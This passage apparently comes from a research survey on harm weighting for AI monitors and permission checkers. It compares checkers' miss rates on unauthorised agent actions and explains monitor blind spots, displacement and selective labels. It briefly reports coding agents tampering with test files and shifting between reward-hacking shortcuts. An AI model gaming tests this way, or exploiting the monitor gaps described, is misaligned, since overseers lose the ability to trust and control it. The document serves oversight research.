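The result for broad requests is weak. Ji and colleagues caution that the mix of tasks explains part of the result. Among job cancellations alone, the miss rate fell from 57% to 46% and then rose to 58% as requests became broader. The confidence intervals for the narrowest and broadest requests also overlap.

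The higher-impact result looks like the effect of a lower threshold. Auto mode blocked more of both the changes the user had authorised and those the user hadn't, as a consequence-weighted rule would require, but it didn't get better at distinguishing them. More than a third of the changes were routine ones that auto mode doesn't send to its classifier. Among the 160 that the classifier did check, it blocked 30% of the unauthorised changes and 32% of the authorised ones, and no choice of harm weights can help much when a monitor can't distinguish the two groups.

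In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason. They ran the same tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker missed 54% of the unauthorised actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the benchmark allowed an agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request never mentioned ownership.

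Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had each checker judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, rules stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| **Codex** | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| **Qwen Code** | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The first column differs slightly from the rates above because the checkers' answers can vary between runs. Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold can't achieve. Most users would probably see a smaller improvement, because Yang and colleagues took the added rules from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will forget some rules.

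Codex rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how much damage it could do. In one run with the rules stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scope.

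Yang and colleagues count these approvals as errors. Some may have been reasonable under the expected-harm rule, since approving an action that is probably unauthorised but does little damage can do less harm than blocking it. But a user who says "only delete my own files" may want the agent to obey even when disobeying would do little harm. An operator who wants this has to count the breach of permission itself as a harm, or require permission even when the risk is low.

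### Changing priorities by rewriting the policy

A classifier trained on labelled examples learns the policy only through the labels, so when the policy changes, developers have to relabel examples and retrain it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two openly available models that instead take a written policy as input, along with the content to be judged. They reason about how the policy applies, then give a verdict. A developer who becomes more worried about one kind of harm can rewrite that part of the policy and use the new version immediately.

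OpenAI trained an internal version, Safety Reasoner, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching human experts' judgements. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, so strictness changes over time without a change to the classifier. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall first pick out relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then examines. This resembles auto mode's two stages, except that the first stage here looks for a topic rather than a violation.

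OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about a policy also takes more computing power, and in some recent launches OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning.

A written policy is also an imprecise way to set a harm weight. "Flag anything that might help someone build a weapon" doesn't specify whether to flag at a 1% chance or a 20% chance, so the developer has to measure how a change in wording affects the error rates. Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternatives to their detection prompt and tested them with Gemini. Some produced fewer misses and some fewer false alarms, but none beat the original on both, so rewording in that test worked like moving a threshold in uneven steps.

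Rewording can do more when it supplies missing facts than when it only asks a model to be more careful. Both kinds of error fell when Yang and colleagues added a rule about whose files the agent could delete, because the rule gave the checker information it had lacked.

### Two settings for security-testing agents

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) recommends different monitors to operators with different priorities. Its benchmark covers agents that do penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. An agent that touches a system outside the agreed limits could disrupt a business or break the law. Five professional testers labelled 4,897 actions and, by majority vote, judged 7.7% of the actions to be out of bounds.

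The researchers tried eight language models as monitors and gave each one five different amounts of context. From the 40 combinations they recommend two.

| Setting | Monitor | Violations caught | Share of flags that are correct | Actions flagged | Cost per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost-sensitive** | GLM-5.2 | 87% | 50% | 13% | $3.22 |
| **Recall-first** | Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 39% | 19% | $4.20 |

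Caldwell and colleagues argue that a missed violation is an actual harm, while a false alarm only sends a legitimate action to a person for review, though too many false alarms tire the reviewers. On the benchmark, the recall-first monitor would catch about 26 more violations and raise about 240 more false alarms. Running costs aside, it is the better choice if a miss is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm.

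That figure depends heavily on the base rate. The benchmark's tasks tempt agents to break the rules, so violations are common. If the two monitors kept the same error rates but only one action in 10,000 were a violation, each additional violation caught would bring about 7,500 additional false alarms. An operator who used the recall-first setting for ordinary coding work could get far more alarms than anyone could read. The researchers also chose and measured the two settings on the same data, running each combination once, so both may do a little worse on other data.

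The monitors output only yes or no, so the researchers had no score to threshold. Instead, they shifted the balance between missed violations and false alarms by changing the model or its context. Giving Opus the whole record of the agent's work, rather than just the user's request and the proposed action, lowered its recall from 94% to 84% and raised the share of its flags that were correct from 39% to 46%. Removing the request had a far larger effect. Given only a general policy and the proposed action, seven of the eight models caught less than 5% of violations.

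### The order of human review

In November 2020 Facebook announced that it would sort posts for human review by their severity, how widely they were spreading and how likely they were to break its rules. Moderators had previously worked through reported posts roughly in the order they arrived. Facebook did not say how it would weight the three factors.

Multiplying severity, the probability of a violation and the expected number of viewers gives a version of expected harm. Suppose severity measures the harm done to each viewer. An insult with a severity of 1, a 90% chance of breaking the rules and 200 expected viewers has an expected harm of 180. A post that may incite violence, with a severity of 50, a 20% chance of breaking the rules and 10,000 expected viewers, has an expected harm of 100,000. Sorting by probability alone would put the insult first.

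But the number of viewers isn't always a good guide to harm. Somebody who posts that they are about to kill themselves may need help within minutes, even if nobody else has seen the post. A platform that simply multiplied the three numbers would put that post near the bottom of the queue.

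## What a weighted monitor can stop seeing

Harm weights direct a monitor towards some kinds of harm and away from others. In the one-clue example, severity-weighted training halved the operator's losses, but the monitor could no longer recognise petty deletions. That is worthwhile only as long as those deletions do little harm and don't become more common.

### Displacement

A harm weight usually reflects how people behaved when the developer collected the data. Once a monitor is running, people who want to cause harm may switch to whatever the operator watches least, a shift criminologists call displacement.

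In game theory's inspection games, an inspector with limited resources chooses what to check, and somebody else chooses what to attempt. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces these games back to arms control problems in the 1960s. Suppose two kinds of harmful action do 10 and 3 units of harm if they succeed. The operator has one unit of attention to divide between them, and the share each kind gets is the probability of stopping an attempt at it.

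| Division of attention | Expected harm from a grave attempt | Expected harm from a lesser attempt | Worst case | Average if both are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All on the grave harm** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Half on each** | 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 3.25 |
| **10 to 3** | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

If people attempt both kinds of harm equally often whatever the operator does, the operator should put all the attention on the grave harm. But anyone who knows this can attempt the lesser harm and succeed every time. If *a* is the share of attention on the grave harm, the highest expected harm per attempt is smallest when 10(1 − *a*) = 3*a*, which gives *a* = 10/13. Any attempt then has an expected harm of at most 30/13, or about 2.3.

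An operator still doesn't have to watch everything. If a third kind of action did 1 unit of harm, the operator's best plan would be to ignore it, because even an attempt that was certain to succeed would do less than 2.3 units.

The calculation assumes that attackers value each harm exactly as much as the operator fears it. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) surveys games without that assumption, in which a defender commits to a random pattern of protection and an attacker learns the pattern before choosing a target. In one example, the defender loses 1 if the first target is attacked while unprotected and 2 if the second is. Yet the best plan protects the first target half the time and the second only a third of the time. The attacker loses 1 for a failed attack on the first target and 4 for one on the second, so lighter protection is enough to deter attacks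 on the second. An operator with perfectly accurate harm weights could therefore still divide attention badly.

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using these games to divide scarce reviewers between fields such as coding, where errors may be frequent but minor, and medicine, where they may be rarer but more serious. They recommend partly random audits, because people can learn a fixed pattern even from small leaks. They haven't tested the proposal, and they acknowledge that the losses and gains would be difficult to estimate.

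### Evidence that people adapt

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, showed how badly a cost-sensitive classifier can do against people who adapt to it. They trained a simple spam filter on 2,893 messages, 481 of them spam, and set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for missing spam. They then calculated how senders who knew the filter would alter their messages if every change carried a penalty.

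| Penalty for blocking a legitimate message | Spam missed before senders adapt | Spam missed after they adapt | Spam missed by a filter that anticipates this |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 94 | 481 | 93 |
| **100** | 124 | 481 | 123 |
| **1,000** | 165 | 481 | 164 |

Once the senders adapted, the ordinary filter missed every spam message at all three penalties, so changing the weights made no difference. The filter that anticipated their response did about as well as if they had never adapted. This result is optimistic because it assumes that each side knows the other's costs, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) calls unrealistic in security settings. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

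Those senders disguised the same harm, but attackers can also switch to a different one, which is called displacement. In data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, Enders and Sandler (1993) found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced the hijackings one for one.

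Displacement is far from universal, though. In a 2009 review, the criminologists Guerette and Bowers covered 102 evaluations of crime prevention, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing has published the figures. Researchers looked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of cases. In 27% they found the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond what the measure had targeted. The closest parallel to what a weighted monitor might cause is offenders switching to another type of offence. For this type of displacement, they found it in 26% of cases and a wider benefit in only 16%. When displacement did occur, it was smaller on average than the gain from the measure.

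Online communities can move more easily than burglars can. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) notes that such communities often move to platforms with weaker moderation after a shutdown.

AI agents can also shift from one kind of misbehaviour to another. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested giving agents a channel for reporting problems and a policy that encouraged them to use it. One type of shortcut rose from 6.9% to 9.4% of runs. But the share of runs in which agents either took that shortcut or tampered with test files fell from 28.3% to 13.9%, so the shift offset only a small part of the benefit.

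Weighting after training doesn't prevent displacement, because a high threshold for petty harms leaves the same gap as a low weight in training. But it can make the gap easier to close. If an unweighted model has learned to recognise the petty harm, the operator can lower the threshold as soon as attempts increase, whereas a weighted model that never learned to recognise it needs retraining.

### Minor events that warn of major ones

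Some events do little harm themselves but make serious harm more likely. Suppose an agent tries to open files that its task doesn't require, and each attempt wastes five minutes of somebody's time. In 2% of cases, the same agent later destroys 1,800 minutes of work. If reviewing the attempt would prevent both losses, it would save an expected 5 + 0.02 × 1,800 = 41 minutes. A weight based only on immediate harm would be 5, about an eighth as much.

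The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is an example. Pieces of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank on many earlier flights. Because those shuttles landed safely, NASA managers came to think of foam loss as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

Safety specialists have long disagreed about whether minor events predict disasters. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. He believed that these accidents had the same causes, so preventing the small ones would also prevent the large ones. Critics such as Fred Manuele reply that nobody can check the figures, because the original records have disappeared, and that serious accidents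 often have different causes from minor ones.

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, supports the critics. An independent panel concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls, for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

The lessons of the two disasters are consistent if what matters is whether the minor and major events share a cause. Earlier foam losses and the damage to Columbia had a common cause, but falls and the refinery explosion mostly did not. Heinrich's ratio can't show whether two kinds of accident share a cause, because any two kinds occur in some ratio, even if they are unrelated. A developer should therefore give extra weight only to minor events that have a plausible link to something worse.

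That link is hard to measure because disasters are rare. If 2% of the file-opening attempts led to a disaster, an operator with records of 100 attempts would have a 13% chance of finding no disasters. If the true rate were 0.2%, the right weight would be 8.6 minutes rather than 41, and 100 records wouldn't be enough to reliably distinguish the two rates.

Applying weights after training helps if the developer has trained the model to recognise the minor event as a separate kind. When somebody discovers the link, the operator can raise that kind's weight from 5 to 41 without retraining. Neither approach helps if annotators labelled the minor events harmless, because the model will have learned to give them low scores.

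### Harm that adds up

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 small, unrequested changes, each wasting half a minute. Blocking a change wastes one minute, so a monitor that judges each change separately should let them all pass, even though together they waste 5,000 minutes. That is the right decision if the only alternative is to block every change, which would waste 10,000 minutes, but not if one review could correct the agent's instructions and prevent most of the changes.

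Judging events separately also fails when harm grows faster than the number of events. For example, one personal detail in a public log may be harmless, but many details about the same person can identify them. Suppose that blocking an action does 1 unit of harm and that *n* details together do 0.001*n*² units. The first detail adds 0.001 and the thousandth adds about 2, so blocking becomes worthwhile at around the 500th. A monitor that weights every detail like the first would never block any.

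Rounding can hide the problem completely. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 on Anthropic's severity scale, and 10,000 zeros still add up to zero.

Applying the weights after training doesn't fix this by itself, because it also treats each item separately. However, an unweighted model's calibrated scores are easier to add up. If 1,000 actions each have a 2% chance of being harmful, the scores add up to 20, the expected number of harmful actions, even if the actions are related. With a harm weight of 99 in the training loss, the scores would add up to about 669, so the operator would have to convert them back to probabilities before adding them.

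An operator can then set a limit on the total for each agent or user. Claude Code's auto mode already keeps a simple count of the actions it blocks, and it escalates to the user after 20 in a session. But accumulated harm comes from the actions it allows, which this count leaves out.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A developer might try to learn harm weights from records of what happened after earlier decisions, but those decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed another crime if released. Similarly, testing a lending algorithm only on approved applicants misrepresents how accurate it would be for everyone who applies.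 A similar problem arises in medicine when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) calls this by its older name, verification bias.

Blocked actions do no harm, so records of real damage come only from actions the monitor allowed. Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful database deletions. The monitor blocks the worst 90, which would have wasted 1,800 minutes each, and allows ten that waste 20 minutes each. The average harm in the records is 20 minutes, but the average across all 100 attempts, had none been blocked, would be 1,622. A developer who retrained the monitor with a weight of 20 for deletions would teach it to neglect them because it had blocked the worst ones.

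Repeated retraining can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision-maker who accepts only applicants with a certain feature, all of whom turn out well. Retraining on the accepted applicants alone pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed, because the data contain no failures to counter this. A monitor retrained this way becomes too lenient, and its records contain nothing to correct the error until a serious deletion has got through.

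Actions that the monitor allowed can also lack labels, because nobody may have connected the damage to the action. If reviewers read only flagged items, the harm in unflagged ones may never enter the training data. More data of the same kind can't solve this. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example that also applies to monitors. One model always predicts "harmless" and another always predicts "harmful". Reviewers know the truth for a quarter of the cases, half of which are harmful, so both models appear wrong half the time. If all the hidden cases are harmless, the first model is wrong 12.5% of the time and the second 87.5%. If all the hidden cases are harmful, the figures are reversed.

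Mansouri also tested a weighted model, which counted each default twice, on 390,644 loan applications from 2012. Only 53,367 of these had a known outcome. The table shows tail loss, the average squared error on the worst 5% of predictions, where lower is better.

| Model | Estimated tail loss, all applicants |
|---|---|
| **Gradient boosting** | 0.733 |
| **Logistic regression, plain** | 0.805 |
| **Logistic regression, defaults weighted** | 0.813 |

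The weighted model had the lowest tail loss of the three among accepted applicants, at 0.661, but the highest among all applicants, so a lender who tested only on known outcomes would have chosen the worst model by this measure. However, the figures for all applicants are estimates that assume rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as similar accepted ones. Nearly half of the applications had credit scores below 660, where nobody had received a loan, so there were no similar accepted applicants to compare them with.

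Checking a few well-chosen hidden cases can remove much of the uncertainty about tail loss. In a separate test, Mansouri hid some known repayment outcomes and then revealed about 16% of them. Choosing which to reveal at random removed 16% of the uncertainty about one measure of tail loss, while choosing those that could change the measure most removed 61%. These weren't always the cases where the model was least certain, because a prediction of 0.5 has the same squared error whichever outcome occurs.

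This method recovers outcomes that already exist, such as unnoticed damage from an allowed action. A blocked deletion has no outcome, so to estimate the damage it would have done, a developer would have to run the deletion in a copy of the system or ask experts.

Applying the weight after training relies on the same biased records, so it produces the same wrong weight. The error is easier to undo, though, because the operator can change the weight from 20 to 1,622 in the decision rule. But if the missing labels also distorted the model's estimates of the probability of harm, the developer has to retrain it either way.

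### When the policy or the agents change

Harm weights in the training loss reflect the policy at the time they were set. A company might later let agents send payments, or decide that deleting a test log matters because auditors need it. If the loss gave test log deletions almost no weight, the model may then need retraining.

Decision-focused learning has the same weakness in a stronger form because it trains a model for one particular decision. Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, note that earlier theory assumed a fixed dataset and objective. They developed two algorithms that update the model as the objective and data change, and proved limits on how much worse these algorithms do than certain ideal strategies. On a problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a limit, the algorithms did better than two standard methods in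 stable and changing conditions.

Decision-focused models can therefore adapt to a change of use if somebody keeps retraining them. But the algorithms also require the true consequences of every option after each decision, including the options not taken. A monitor's operator doesn't see what a blocked action would have done, which is the problem of selective labels.

*On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) tested whether small changes to a model's inputs could spoil its decisions. It compared ten decision-focused methods with ordinary training on three problems: finding the shortest route across a map, choosing investments and selecting items within a limit. Farhat altered the inputs to increase either the prediction error or the loss from the resulting decision as much as possible.

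On the route and investment problems, the models' predictions were close to the true values and their decisions were robust. On the item-selection problem, many models made good decisions from inaccurate predictions. The models with the best decisions were the most robust to changes aimed at their predictions but the least robust to changes aimed at their decisions. Farhat hypothesizes that a model is more fragile when its decisions are good but its predictions are inaccurate.

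This is only indirect evidence about a change of policy, because Farhat changed the inputs but not the objective, and none of the methods was weighted cross-entropy. But the same weakness could matter. If a model's outputs are useful only for one decision, an operator with a different decision to make has no accurate estimate to use.

Applying harm weights after training avoids retraining the monitor when only those weights change, but both approaches can fail when an agent gains a new capability. A monitor trained without examples of agents making payments may score payments badly under either approach, and it then needs new examples as well as new weights.

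### Unweighted training has blind spots too

Training without harm weights favours whatever is common, which is why the one-clue monitor missed the ten worst commands. In the inspection game, this blind spot would be more dangerous than the one from weighting. If a monitor can learn to recognise only one of the two harms, and the lesser one is much more common in the training data, ordinary training would put all the attention on the lesser harm, leaving a worst case of 10. Severity weights large enough to redirect that attention would reduce the worst case to 3. Reaching 2.3 would require some attention to both harms.

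Mansouri's loan results also suggest that weighting was a small part of the problem there, since switching to gradient boosting made far more difference than removing the weights did.

A developer who uses weights can give every kind of harm a weight above zero. The robot study's formula, 1 + λ*c*, does this by giving an event of severity 0 a weight of 1. A model learns nothing from the labels of examples with zero weight. Even with a minimum weight, a limited model may not learn to recognise petty harms. Keeping the largest weights moderate also preserves more of the effective sample size.

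## How harm weights are set

Someone has to choose the harm weights, whether they are applied during training or afterwards. Each weight must be a ratio showing roughly how many times worse one error is than another. Most severity labels don't provide this because they form an ordinal scale, which only ranks harms from mild to grave. A ratio scale, such as minutes or money, does allow the comparison, since 20 is twice as much as 10.

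### Turning levels into ratios

Suppose a developer has labelled harms from level 1 to level 4 and considers a false alarm as bad as missing a level 1 harm. The table shows two ways to convert the levels into weights, with the thresholds that follow from Elkan's rule.

| Level | Weight, equal steps | Threshold | Weight, tenfold steps | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 33% | 10 | 9% |
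| 3 | 3 | 25% | 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Weights that rise in equal steps and weights that rise in tenfold steps rank the harms in the same order, but they can lead to different decisions. With equal steps, a monitor should pass a command that has a 2% chance of a level 4 harm, but with tenfold steps it should flag the command, because the threshold is about 200 times lower. The order of a review queue can change too. With equal steps, a 50% chance of a level 2 harm ranks above a 10% chance of a level 4 harm, because their expected harms are 1 and 0.4. With tenfold steps, the expected harms are 5 and 100, so the order reverses.

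*AI Harmonics* (2025) defends ordinal scales because annotators can agree on the order of harms without agreeing on how far apart they are. They may all place financial loss between minor inconvenience and bodily harm, yet disagree about whether the two gaps are equal. That is a good reason to collect rankings, but a ranking isn't enough to choose between a likely small harm and an unlikely large one.

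Researchers often do arithmetic on the levels anyway. In *MME-Safety* (2026), GPT-4o scores the harm behind each test item from 0 to 10, where 1 to 3 means minor and reversible and 7 to 10 means lethal or catastrophic. The benchmark averages these scores, so ten harms scored at 1 count as much as one scored at 10. Annotator agreement, which Kang and Mussmann used to weight errors, does produce ratios, but they measure how clear a case is rather than how harmful it is.

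### Asking the public

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, tried to measure severity in amounts of money rather than levels. They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content. Each person saw a random half of the types and said how much they would fine the person who posted each one and how much Facebook should spend to remove it before other content. Respondents could enter any number. For comparison, they also rated how upsetting the content was on a five-point scale.

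On the five-point scale, Americans rated child exploitation imagery, the worst type, 1.88 times as high as clickbait, the mildest. When they could give any amount, the ratio was almost 15. In every country, severity grew roughly exponentially from the mildest type to the most severe, by about 3% per place in the American ranking. A five-point scale hides this growth because nobody can give a rating above "extremely upsetting".

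The figure of 15 is still not a usable harm weight. People's answers went as high as 10^17, so Jiang and colleagues capped the top 5% of values, then rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 550,000. Someone whose fines ran from $100 to $1,000 therefore ended up with the same range as someone whose fines ran from $1 to $1,000, although the highest fine was 10 times the lowest for the first person and 1,000 times the lowest for the second. The rescaled averages show how consistently people put a type of content near the top of their own range. The raw answers are public, so someone could calculate the ratios within each person's answers instead. But a fine would still partly reflect how much the poster is to blame, as well as how much harm the post does.

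Countries ranked the 66 types very differently. Depictions of self-injury and the sexualisation of minors each differed by 45 places between the countries that ranked them highest and lowest. For 18 of the types, the gap was at least 33 places. Countries agreed most about the gravest and mildest types and least about those in the middle, where the ranking of marijuana sales varied most. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because each type had only about 100 ratings per country and types next to each other in the ranking had similar averages. A large gap in rank can also be a fairly small gap in weight. On the American curve, moving 45 places changes the rescaled severity by a factor of about 3.7.

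People also differ in how they use a scale. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) note that some raters use only the ends and others cluster around a few scores, so a 3 from one group may not mean the same as a 3 from another. They measure whether a rater's higher scores go with worse violations, which helps a developer choose raters who can tell degrees of harm apart, although those raters' scores are still ordinal.

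### What experts look at

Ordinary users may not know about less obvious harms, such as those from selling prescription drugs online. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 experts, most of them in content moderation, and 12 ordinary social media users. Each participant sorted cards naming 20 categories of content and explained the order.

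The researchers identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect severity, including scale, urgency, intent and the vulnerability of the people involved. These dimensions can compound, so harassment by thousands of people is worse than harassment by one, and worse still if the target is a child. Participants almost always ranked direct harm to children first, and many ranked it above coordinated attacks on large numbers of adults. A formula that multiplied severity by the number of victims would often contradict these rankings.

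Industry experts and ordinary users disagreed most noticeably about content that promotes self-injury and eating disorders, which the experts considered more severe. Some participants reasoned that viewers can choose whether to act on such content. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that some groups may not be well suited to judge some harms. They did not design their framework to rank or quantify harms, so it is mainly useful as a checklist for setting weights. One item on it is urgency, which the view-count formula for Facebook's review queue left out when it put a suicidal post near the bottom.

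### Fitting weights to labelled prompts

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyAnalyst*, derive weights from data. Their system judges whether an AI model should answer a prompt, in four steps:

1. A language model lists everybody whom a helpful answer could affect.
2. For each of them, it lists actions that could do harm or good, and the effects of each action.
3. It labels each effect by likelihood (low, medium or high), extent (minor, significant, substantial or major) and whether the effect is immediate.
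4. A formula multiplies the weights for the action, likelihood, extent and immediacy of each effect, then adds up the results, with benefits counting against harms.

Large models produced 18.5 million of these labels and other details for about 19,000 prompts. Li and colleagues used this data to train two small models to do the first three steps. The formula in the fourth step has 28 weights, which they set to the values that best predicted the labels of 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

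The resulting classifier had an average F1 of 81.2 on public benchmarks, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard, the best of the other specialised classifiers, and 81.6 for GPT-4. It was much slower than WildGuard, taking about six seconds per prompt instead of 0.22.

But the fitted weights are strange measures of harm. Defamation had the highest weight of any harmful action, above harm to children. Low-likelihood effects had almost zero weight, however bad they were. Minor effects also had almost zero weight, and every extent above minor had the same weight, so a major harm counted no more than a significant one. It took about 13 benefits to offset one comparable harm.

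These results make sense because the weights were fitted to yes-or-no labels, with every mistake counted the same. The fitting therefore gave weight to whatever separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. If defamation appears mostly in the analyses of prompts labelled harmful, it gets a high weight whether or not it does much damage. Weights fitted this way recover the labellers' boundary between safe and unsafe, but they can't measure how much worse one violation is than another. The total also depends on how many effects the language model lists, which could be about 90 to 700 per prompt at the reported averages.

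An operator can replace the fitted weights with their own without retraining the two small models, which may be the method's most useful feature. Li and colleagues warn that adding up harms and benefits is not enough for safe decisions, because some values can't be measured in the same units.

Later papers differ on whether to score likelihood and severity separately. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) does, and bases likelihood on the particular user, so advice to take on a large debt gets a higher likelihood score if the user has no income. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines the two into four levels, and puts a very likely moderate harm in the same top level as a high-severity one. The combined levels are convenient for reporting, but a developer who used them as weights and then multiplied by likelihood would count likelihood twice.

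### Recovering a ratio from comparisons

People find it hard to state the ratio of harm between two kinds of error, but they may be able to choose between two classifiers. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) shows how to infer the ratio from such choices. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, each ratio has exactly one best threshold, so the threshold a person likes best reveals their ratio. Their satisfaction falls steadily as the threshold moves away from it in either direction, so one comparison can rule out a whole range of thresholds, and a binary search can halve the remaining range in each round.

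Suppose an operator feels that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm but can't state that ratio. Her best threshold for flagging an item is a 10% probability of harm. She sees results for 10,000 items whose probabilities of harm are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

| Round | She prefers | She rejects | Range left for the threshold | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 misses, 2,813 false alarms (threshold 25%) | 1,250 misses, 1,250 false alarms (50%) | 0–50% | at least 1 |
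| 2 | 78 misses, 3,828 false alarms (12.5%) | 313 misses, 2,813 false alarms (25%) | 0–25% | at least 3 |
| 3 | 78 misses, 3,828 false alarms (12.5%) | 20 misses, 4,395 false alarms (6.25%), and 176 misses, 3,301 false alarms (18.75%) | 6.25–18.75% | 4.3 to 15 |

In the third round, the lower threshold would avoid 59 misses but add 566 false alarms, or almost ten for each miss avoided, which is slightly more than she will accept. The higher threshold would avoid fewer than six false alarms for each extra miss, too few to justify the miss. Two more rounds would narrow the range to about three percentage points. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) notes that each round needs at most three comparisons, so all five rounds take no more than 15.

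Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried this on ten people, using a classifier for breast cancer. The participants' choices implied that a missed cancer was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers then showed each person 15 more pairs, and for nine of the ten, the recovered ratio predicted at least 87% of the choices. When asked directly how much worse a miss was, nobody could answer with full confidence. The study had no other method to compare with, and none of the participants reported more than some knowledge of healthcare.

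The method is less precise for grave harms. A search that narrows the threshold only to a range of three percentage points can't distinguish a ratio of 100 from a ratio of 1,000, because both thresholds lie between 0 and 1%. The true ratio behind the estimate of 31 could be anywhere from 20 to 63. Ten rounds would narrow the range to about 0.1 percentage points, but the operator would then be comparing classifiers that differ by only a few errors.

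*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) suggests a rougher version that needs no search, which is to rank a few example outcomes and work out which ratios are consistent with the ranking. Somebody who would rather have 300 extra false alarms than ten extra misses considers a miss at least 30 times as bad as a false alarm. The example outcomes should give numbers of errors, or state the base rate, because a ratio between error rates, like the weights of 50, 5 and 2 for Gemini's probes, means something different from a ratio between numbers of errors.

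### Counting losses in common units

Sometimes a developer can measure both errors in the same unit, such as money. Auditors who wrongly pass a failing company may be liable to its creditors, while a solvent company that they wrongly fail may lose access to credit. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* cites estimates that the first error costs about 35 times as much as the second in one study and 10 to 50 times as much in another. The second estimate spans a fivefold range even though both errors involve money.

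For monitors of coding agents, time is often the natural unit of harm, since records can show how long people spent restoring a database or waiting for approval. In medicine, economists use the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in full health as one and a year in worse health as less. If a missed tumour lost two quality-adjusted life years on average and an unnecessary biopsy lost 0.01, the missed tumour would get 200 times the weight. But Huang (2026) notes in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* that some consequences of a wrong diagnosis, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to measure precisely.

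Harm weights are harder to set when one scale has to cover different kinds of loss. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks on five levels of severity. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing other people's reasons. Harm was "substantial" if it reached up to 99 casualties or $100 million, and "catastrophic" above a million deaths or $100 billion. If the human and financial limits at each level are treated as equal, a casualty counts the same as about $1 million at the lower level, and a death the same as $100,000 at the higher one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions at each level may not be equivalent.

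They also numbered the levels 1 to 5 and averaged them. AI with dangerous capabilities scored 3.49 and false information scored 3.44, which is almost the same. But the experts' average probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. If catastrophes account for most of the harm, the risk from dangerous capabilities is more than one and a half times as large.

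### When one guess dominates

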